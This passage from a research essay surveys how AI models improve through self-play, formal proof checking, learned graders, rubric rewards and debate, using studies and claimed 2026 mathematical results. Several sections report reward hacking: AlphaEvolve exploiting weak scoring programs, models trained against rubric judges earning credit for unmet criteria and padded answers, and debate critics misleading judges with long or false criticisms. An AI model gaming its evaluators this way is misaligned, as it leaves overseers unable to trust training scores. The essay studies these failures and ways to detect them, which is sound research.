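Translation errors do little harm at this stage. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is still a valid problem, and Lean still checks the answer correctly. A mistranslated problem may be too easy to be much use for training, but it can't train the network to treat a false statement as true. The error would be serious if someone announced the disproof of the faulty version as a disproof of the theorem itself.

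For the hardest problems, the team added what it called test-time reinforcement learning. A language model wrote a very large number of variants of a single problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then trained only on those variants and the original problem. If the problem is to prove an inequality for any number of variables, for example, AlphaProof may be able to prove the two-variable case and learn from that proof.

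AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people translated the problems into Lean by hand. It solved three of the six, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A companion program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

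Other provers soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that also uses tree search, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad. AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for university students.

### Self-play on formal statements

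AlphaProof's statements were all derived from problems written by people. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) has a model write new ones, acting as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes a theorem and its proof and writes a related statement. The prover then attempts that statement many times and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. Like Absolute Zero's proposer, the conjecturer learns to write statements that the prover can only just prove.

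Expert iteration on a fixed list lacks this supply of suitable statements. STP proved more than a quarter of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large set of contest-style problems, compared with 13.2 percent for the best earlier result from expert iteration. It had practised on those statements, but without seeing their proofs. On the much harder PutnamBench, it solved only 8 of 644 problems, even with 3,200 attempts at each.

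*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for programs. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver writes Rust code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Verus, a verification tool for Rust, checks the proof. On one test, the trained model solved up to 9.6 times as many problems at the first attempt as models that did not use self-play. Formal verification was essential, and so was telling the proposer how difficult the solver had found earlier problems.

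Both studies used small models that did not come near the level of expert mathematicians or programmers. But the studies show that a loop can produce its own formal problems without the decline seen in R-Zero when majority answers became less reliable.

### Search against a score

In some problems, the goal is to find the best object of a certain kind, such as the fastest algorithm or the tightest packing, and a short program can score any candidate. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues at DeepMind used such scores to guide a search. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of scored programs. It repeatedly prompts a Gemini model to change some of the better programs, runs the new program and adds it to the collection with its score.

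AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 followed from an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time. Gemini's parameters did not change during the search, so this was amplification without distillation.

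The scoring program must have no loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner report that AlphaEvolve readily exploited weaknesses in loosely written scoring programs, such as numerical error.

TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul, Koceja, Li and colleagues presented in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), adds the missing training step. It takes an open model with about 120 billion parameters and trains it on its own attempts at a single problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best attempt matters. TTT-Discover therefore raises a quantity of the form

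log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the score and a larger β gives more weight to rare high scores. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 in one attempt out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 0.5 and 0.01, so ordinary training prefers the safe policy. With β = 10 the quantity is 5.0 for the safe policy and 5.4 for the risky one, so TTT-Discover prefers the one that occasionally succeeds.

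One of its test problems was Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The numbers from 1 to 2n are split into two equal groups, and for each k, one counts the pairs, with one number from each group, that differ by exactly k. The goal is to find how small the largest of these counts can be, as a share of n, when n is large. The best bound people had found was 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered it to 0.380924 and TTT-Discover to 0.380876.

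In this experiment, a model of fixed size trained on its own output, with no new human examples, and beat the best human result. Few if any published experiments match the conclusion of the five-premise argument more closely. But the improvement over the human record was only about 0.013 percent, the model trained for a single problem, and people supplied both the problem and the method of scoring answers.

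### The results of 2026

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that human mathematicians soon improved the model's counterexample. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August. In September the company announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years.

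On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the released results cover roughly 9 percent of them. Of the 372, the company counted 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating a standard method of approximation is NP-hard, which means that no fast algorithm is likely to exist. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and thought its central construction was "completely new" and bizarre. She still suspected a more natural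 proof existed. Lean had checked the paper's proof, but apparently no person had yet understood it.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie within a vertical strip, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. In October, OpenAI's model had ruled out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

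The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified it within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists what they checked.

- The formal statement is right. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement and no other. The community wrote a file containing only the statement, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
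- The proof is valid. Several proof checkers accepted it, including some that third parties had written in other programming languages.

These checks guard against most of the tricks Rute described a year earlier, and a proof that exploits a bug in one checker is unlikely to pass them all.

The third premise passes this test. Nobody could have judged 17 million lines by reading them, but the checkers handled them the same way they would a beginner's proof. A long chain of reasoning is also less risky here than in iterated amplification. The October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, and that proof depends on two other new results in the release. If they were written in ordinary prose, an error in either result could carry over into the proof unnoticed. Once all three are in Lean, its kernel checks the whole chain.

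According to Leech and colleagues, 42 percent of the October results had a complete Lean proof by October 10, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Checking that a statement matches can be quick when the definitions already exist. For example, the statement of the October zeta result takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's zeta function.

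In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI solved some of the problems alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, slightly less than the share among human results over the past decade, so the models are not just searching for examples that break conjectures. AI has gone past what mathematicians had achieved, at least on problems that someone has already stated.

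### What is known about how the models were trained

It is much less clear how the models became so good, because the companies have said more about how they used the models than about how they trained them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced the October results, gives the amount of computation used on each problem and points to ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but does not describe the training.

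The OpenAI team whose experimental model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad said it had concentrated on general reinforcement learning methods that could improve reasoning in many fields, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for the contest, as Willison noted at the time. It also reasoned for hours, whereas OpenAI's o1 had reasoned for seconds, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*. So reinforcement learning contributed, but the reward may not have come from an exact proof checker. A learned judge can also grade written proofs, as the next section explains.

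More is known about what happened after the models were trained. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's estimate of the cost of the ten August results. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the timetable for the Navier–Stokes proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises press reports on how Alpöge worked.

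| Result | Work at run time | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems, August 2026 | Tokens worth about $2,000 in total | Prepared the papers, with the model's help | thezvi |
| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | About 88 hours by a team of agents, then 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof | Chose the problem, after hearing rumours that others had solved it | Willison |
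| 372 open problems, October 2026 | The equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, on average | Chose the problems and wrote the prompts | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Months of repeated work with Claude | An expert guided the search | Torres |

Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is a lot of thinking, but Leech and colleagues put it very roughly at $100 to $1,000, an amount that customers could already have spent on earlier models. Most of the October results also came from one prompt to one agent, as Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports. A better model probably explains more of the October advance than longer searches do. OpenAI itself credited a "step change" in its internal model when it explained why it had attempted Navier–Stokes. That improvement could have come from a larger network, better pretraining, more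 reinforcement learning or all three, and nothing OpenAI has published separates them. (The October zeta result is an exception, since OpenAI did not obtain it by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computation.)

The solutions clearly drew on existing human mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his, and two papers that use it, in the solutions to two completely unrelated problems. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on the literature, so this doesn't make the results less original. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, the models started with a vast stock of human ideas, and some of their advantage may come from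 knowing more of them than any one person can.

The Riemann proof also depended on a person during the search. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started from a simpler setting and steered the work towards a setting where two ideas might combine. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This was a powerful form of amplification, but not a closed loop, because an expert worked with the model for months.

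Even the claim that no new human data was used is hard to check. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge for almost a year, and they had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. According to Willison, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. Popular AI's *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI later denied that its researchers and agents had accessed the pair's private data, but said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. No evidence shows that their drafts contributed to the proof. Still, a company with working mathematicians among its customers regularly receives new human mathematics.

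The evidence is therefore split across different systems. AlphaProof's loop is well documented, but its 2024 result fell short of the best human contestants. The models of 2026 went far beyond human mathematicians, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of that came from training the models on their own output. TTT-Discover has both a documented loop and a better-than-human result, but on a very small scale. Researchers also dispute whether RLVR extends a model's abilities or only makes it more reliable, but the experiments behind that dispute used much smaller models, so they don't settle the question either.

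### What the checker leaves open

Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can generate endless open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but solving most of them would teach us nothing about anything else. Tao worries that AI is using up good problems faster than mathematicians can replace them.

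This limits the fourth premise, the supply of suitable problems, even where the third holds perfectly. STP's conjecturer learns to write statements that are hard to prove, but hard statements aren't always interesting. A better reward might count how often a new theorem helps prove others. For example, four other papers in the October release cite the zeta result. But if models wrote all the papers, they could learn to cite one another for no good reason, and a theorem's importance sometimes becomes clear only decades later.

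People chose the problems behind the 2026 record and often had to work out what the problems meant. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, some of them ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website and decided on the most sensible version of each. A proof checker could not have replaced his judgment, because every version is a legitimate statement in Lean.

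A correct answer to the official question can also disappoint the people who asked it. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, the Navier–Stokes proof seems to qualify for the $1 million prize, but only through a "controversial loophole". On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster presented a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Mathematicians could see that it was stronger, but a model could not have learned from the earlier Lean proof that it should keep going.

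Definitions raise the same difficulty. A good definition picks out an idea that shortens many later proofs and suggests new questions, but Lean accepts any definition that obeys its rules. Lean also doesn't require a proof to be understandable. Torres reports that written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

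## Training signals for work that has no exact checker

Lean could check the Riemann proof because people had already stated the hypothesis in a formal language. No program can check a medical answer, a research plan or an essay in this way. Instead, the reward usually comes from a judge, a language model that reads and scores answers. For the third premise to hold here, the judge has to identify answers that are better than any person could write. It also has to stay accurate while training pushes the model being trained towards answers the judge scores highly.

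### Grading written proofs

Proofs in ordinary language are the easiest case, because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. Rewarding only the final answer isn't enough, since a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and many theorems have no final answer to check.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for such proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader reads a proof, lists its errors and gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the mathematicians' score.

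Under this reward, a grader that correctly gives a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if every error it lists is made up. The researchers therefore trained a second model to grade the grader, again starting from expert scores. This model checks whether the listed errors exist and whether they justify the score, and its mark multiplies the grader's reward. By the second model's own marks, the average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's scores stayed as accurate.

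The model that writes the proofs must also criticise its own work. Leaving aside a check on the format, its reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

where s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the mark for its self-criticism. Suppose the proof is worthless, so s = 0. If the model declares it perfect, the reward is 0. If it admits the failure and explains it correctly, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing its own errors before it finishes.

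As the model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, so the grader has to be trained on new labelled examples. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The grader assesses each new proof many times, and the second model checks every error the grader reports. A proof gets a low label if enough assessments find errors that the second model confirms, and a label of 1 if none finds a confirmed error. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

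The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 points out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Mathematicians graded both results. For each problem, the model generated 64 initial proofs, evaluated each one 64 times and improved the best for up to 16 rounds, so the results reflect amplification as well as training. These results are the best evidence that a loop can outperform strong human contestants without an exact checker, although the loop needed expert labels to start.

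As in the earlier worked example, repeated grading doesn't catch errors that the grader never detects. If the grader detects a certain error in one reading out of ten, 64 independent readings all miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if it never detects the error, the automatic procedure labels the proof as correct, and the next grader learns to accept that kind of error.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a similar grader, which accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate readings. An error that a single reading catches one time in ten would still get past all eight 43 percent of the time. The grader scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs, well ahead of GPT-5.5, but it still gives many wrong verdicts on advanced problems.

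### Lists of criteria

For most other work, people disagree about what a good answer is, or can't say it in one sentence. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) splits the judgement into a list of criteria, called a rubric. A language model writes a rubric for each question with the help of a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional matters of style and common mistakes. A judge then decides which criteria an answer meets. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted share,

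R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 to asking how long the pain has lasted and 2 to plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

Grading an answer against a rubric is easier than writing the answer without seeing the rubric. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used this advantage to train a model to plan research. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a rubric of ten things that a good plan for that goal should include. Qwen3-30B-A3B then wrote plans, and a frozen copy of the same model graded them against the rubrics. The grader also checked each relevant part of a plan against seven general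 guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding needless effort.

Twenty-five machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the plans a model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70 percent of the time and rated its plans 7.9 out of 10 on average, up from 7.3 before training. They found the new plans more thorough, but these won only 44 percent of comparisons on how clear they were to carry out and 36 percent on feasibility.

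A model can therefore improve at open-ended planning by grading itself, at least when it has rubrics from human papers to grade with. But the experts judged the plans without anyone carrying them out. The rubrics also describe what the original researchers did, so a plan with a better route to the same goal could lose marks for leaving out their steps.

### How long quality keeps rising

Goel and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training grader, grade the plans during training. Both graders' scores rose until about step 120. After that, the training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers therefore used the model from step 100.

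This is usually called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 for reward models, networks that learn to predict people's preferences. Real quality rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Two studies have since found the same pattern with rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science questions, with the small model GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an outside grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the much better GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

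| Training judge | Task | Outside score rose until | What happened next | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B | Research plans | About step 120 | It stopped following the training score | Goel and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Step 240 | It fell from 31% to about 28% by step 600 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | About step 200 | It fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600 | Yang and colleagues |
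| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Step 200 | It lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | The end of the run | It was still rising | Mahmoud and colleagues |

The step counts are only roughly comparable, because the runs used different data and settings. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training judge's score had risen to 72 percent by the time the outside score had fallen to about 28 percent. A judge that is merely generous would not cause this divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a judge that adds the same bonus to every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so training against it does no harm. Over-optimisation requires systematic errors that favour certain kinds of answer.

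Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the apparent learning was of this sort. Every 25 steps, they asked three frontier models whether the answers met the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three models judged unmet rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. GPT-4o-mini often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion or was merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) likewise found judges giving high marks for information entirely absent from the answer.

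With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share in medicine stayed between 15 and 21 percent and didn't grow. But the better judge didn't make the answers better overall. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they saw the medical rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

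The judge had mostly applied the rubrics correctly, but the rubrics were incomplete. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something in the answer, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead a patient.

Several methods reduce the damage. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would raise the score every time. In science, scores fell 16.4 points from their peak when half the criteria were ignored, compared with 21.5 points when none were. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) makes the model learn less from scores that seem unreliable. An independent judge scored the trained model 0.317, compared with 0.271 for a model trained the ordinary way, even though the judge used in training scored the STAR-GRPO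 model slightly lower.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' score. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, although stopping also ends the improvement.

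### Models that judge themselves

A person or a document has to supply a rubric's content. Some researchers have tried to do without both. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write instructions and then answer them, while a separate reward model scored the answers. The Llama model received more reward for writing answers that scored high and for writing instructions that led to low-scoring answers.

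With one of the reward models they tried, the model sometimes learned to answer most requests in Python, even those that didn't call for code. Kuba and colleagues switched to a better reward model and added a second reward, for which a frozen copy of the Llama model rated each exchange on a seven-point checklist. The trained model then won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the original on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Ties count separately, so a model compared with itself wins only a third. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about equally well, at 40.9 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits how far the method can go.

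Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge altogether. One model, the proposer, writes a question q and a hint h. A second model, the generator, answers the question without the hint. If that answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_T, the proposer's reward is

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)]

minus penalties for long hints and repeated questions. Here a_<t stands for the tokens before a_t, and π is the probability the generator gives to the next token. The reward is high when the hint makes the generator much less likely to give its original answer. If the hint lowers every token's probability from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, δ is about 0.22. If the generator already knew what the hint says, δ is close to zero. The generator then trains to prefer the answers it gives with hints to those it gives without them.

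However, δ measures only how much the hint changes the answer. A confidently worded hint can make a model replace a correct date with a false one, and δ will be just as large as if the hint had corrected a mistake. Huang, Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealised version, but the guarantee is useful only if hints usually improve answers. Their largest reported gains were 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 on AIME 2025.

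*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge but trained it along with the other models. A judge that learned from its own scores would reinforce its own biases, so *J-Zero* used pairs of answers in which the way each answer was produced should indicate which is better. In one kind of pair, the better answer comes from the solver, which trains to answer questions, and the worse one comes from the challenger, which trains only to set hard tasks. In the other kind, the solver answers a task in parts and the challenger combines them. The combined answer should be better than the solver's answer in a single attempt. This second kind applies Christiano's idea of amplification to the judge.

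Claude Opus 4.8 checked whether the pairs were in the right order. The solver beat the challenger 88 percent of the time at first and about 66 percent later, as the tasks became harder. The answers built from parts won 21 percent of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half until the fourth, then their win rate rose to between 70 and 80 percent. These pairs therefore mostly taught the judge the wrong order for three rounds, because splitting a task helps only once the model can do the parts reliably.

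Even so, the 4-billion-parameter solver improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at round two. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds. The table shows average scores for this solver.

| Training | Eleven tests with checkable answers | Three open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Self-play with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Self-play with a judge that also trains | 54.4 | 20.8 |

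Training the judge clearly helped most on the open-ended tests, but even there the frozen judge accounts for about 60 percent of the improvement. That judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data that people and AI had selected together. J-Zero's "zero data" label doesn't count this preference data. The solver may have spent ten rounds learning human preferences already encoded in the reward model.

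*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model for a difficult programming problem that comes without tests, without having to judge its attempts at that problem. The model invents related problems, writing a program first and then a problem statement that fits it, so that running the program supplies the answers, as in Absolute Zero. It trains on these problems and then attempts the original.

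On a set of hard programming problems, self-play raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B by 35 percentage points without any check on the original problem. A majority vote did slightly better than self-play when the correct solution was the model's most common one, but it usually failed and did worse than self-play when the correct solution was the second most common. On problems that the untrained model solved in at most 10 percent of attempts, self-play gained almost nothing. Self-play also needs a program that can run, so it helps when a particular problem has no tests, but not with essays or research plans.

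### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge that can't find a flaw alone may recognise it when someone points it out. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train models by debate, a form of self-play in which two models argue and a judge decides who wins, as the rules do in Go. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers, and assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), this training made the judge more accurate.

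In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked whether debate also makes the debating model better at its task. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on contest mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The model wrote a solution as the solver, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. If a share r of the votes accepted the solution, the solver's reward was r and the critic's was 1 − r. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

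| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Exact answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with exact answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. Without debate, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. The judge could solve only 67 percent of the problems itself, and both methods trained the model to solve more than that, which is direct evidence that checking can be easier than solving.

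During this training, debate mainly kept the judge's accuracy from falling as the solutions became more persuasive, but did not raise it. The critic could also fool the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors. In a similar experiment on easier mathematics, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge with false criticisms.

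*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses tests on code and logic to identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In two pairings of models, neither condition held and debate had no effect. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues, however, found that a second round in which the solver could reply made up for a weaker judge.

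People may judge debates better than weak models do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* indicates. That is encouraging for human oversight of AI, but a loop with human judges needs new human data in every round.

### Answers from the world

The world itself can decide whether some answers are right, after a delay. Suppose a model forecasts that an event will happen with probability p, and let o be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward

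1 − (p − o)²

is highest on average when p is the true probability. For an event with a 70 percent chance, a forecast of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 earns 0.75. The model has no judge to please, and the rule works equally well for a forecaster far better than any person.

But the rewards arrive slowly. If each outcome takes a year, ten rounds of training take ten years. A developer can save time by asking about events that have already happened but are too recent to appear in the model's training text. However, the supply of such events is limited, and information about the outcome can leak into the question. Forecasting also trains a model only to predict events, and deciding what to do requires other skills as well.

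Experiments can test a plan more directly. Goel and colleagues describe carrying out a plan as the ideal way to evaluate it, but found this too slow and expensive to use for training. Someone also has to choose what to measure. If a drug trial records only blood pressure after eight weeks, its results can't be used to reward a model for avoiding harm that appears after five years.

Kuba and colleagues expect self-play to go beyond what people know about the physical world once AI systems can collect their own data. A loop that uses experimental results might still run without new human data in the sense used here, because those results are not human judgements, but it would no longer be closed in Schaul's sense.

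Results that arrive slowly may be more useful for correcting a judge than for rewarding the model directly. If a laboratory can carry out only one plan in a thousand, the judge can score them all, and the one result shows whether the judge scored that plan correctly. Over time, these results could reveal a blind spot in the judge that rereading the plans would not. This would work only if the results arrived before training had led the model to exploit a different weakness in the judge.

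### Do better models make better judges?

One view is that judging is easier than doing, so each improvement in the model also provides a better judge for the next round. Three results support this. The proof grader kept up with the proof writer for two rounds without human labels, a model in the debate experiment surpassed its own judge, and training the judge in J-Zero made progress last longer.

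The opposing view is that models built in similar ways share blind spots, which a model can learn to exploit during training. The best evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B did, but that the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A better judge makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be just as easy to exploit. A panel of similar judges would also help less than its size suggests. Self-grading has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues' grader was poor at noticing wasted effort, and the plans became more wasteful while it scored them as more efficient.

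Which view is right probably depends on whether the faults are visible in the answer. A proof's errors are all on the page, so more careful reading can find them, but a research plan can read well and still fail because of a fact that nobody knew when they judged it. The third premise therefore looks plausible for written proofs, at least up to contest level. In the experiments on medical answers and research plans, training produced real gains over the first 100 to 240 steps, but then performance declined or stalled unless the judge was much better than the cheap ones developers often use.

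The researchers in these experiments detected over-optimisation by consulting a stronger model or an answer key, neither of which would be available for a model past human level. Goel and colleagues point out that the developer of a frontier model has no stronger model to consult and would need human experts. Once the model had surpassed those experts, the developer could not tell from its answers whether a rising score meant real progress or the kind of decline seen in Yang and colleagues' medical run, and would have to wait for real-world results.

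## Whether the gains reach open-ended research

A computer can check some of the work in a research project in seconds, while other work takes years to judge. The fifth premise, that the gains reach open-ended research, can therefore hold for some of this work and not the rest.

### The parts of a project, from easiest to hardest to check

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model learns mathematics with less computation if its training problems come in order of difficulty. She writes a program that sorts the problems and trains the model. She runs the program with various settings, compares the results with training in random order, and decides whether the difference is real. She had to choose the question before doing any of this, and somebody has to decide afterwards whether the answer matters.

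| Part of the work | In this project | What checks it | Usual wait | How reliable the check is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | The program that sorts and trains | Tests | Seconds or minutes | High, if the tests are good |
| Running and tuning experiments | Finding the settings with the best score | Score on problems kept for testing | Hours or days | Fairly high, though luck can raise a score |
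| Reading results | Deciding whether the order caused the improvement | More experiments, other researchers | Days to months | Moderate |
| Choosing questions | Picking this project over others | How the project turns out | Months | Low |
| Judging importance | Deciding whether people should train models differently | Later work that builds on it | Years | Low, and experts disagree |

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025), a paper by two Meta researchers, divides AI research in a similar way, from identifying problems through designing and running experiments to analysing errors.

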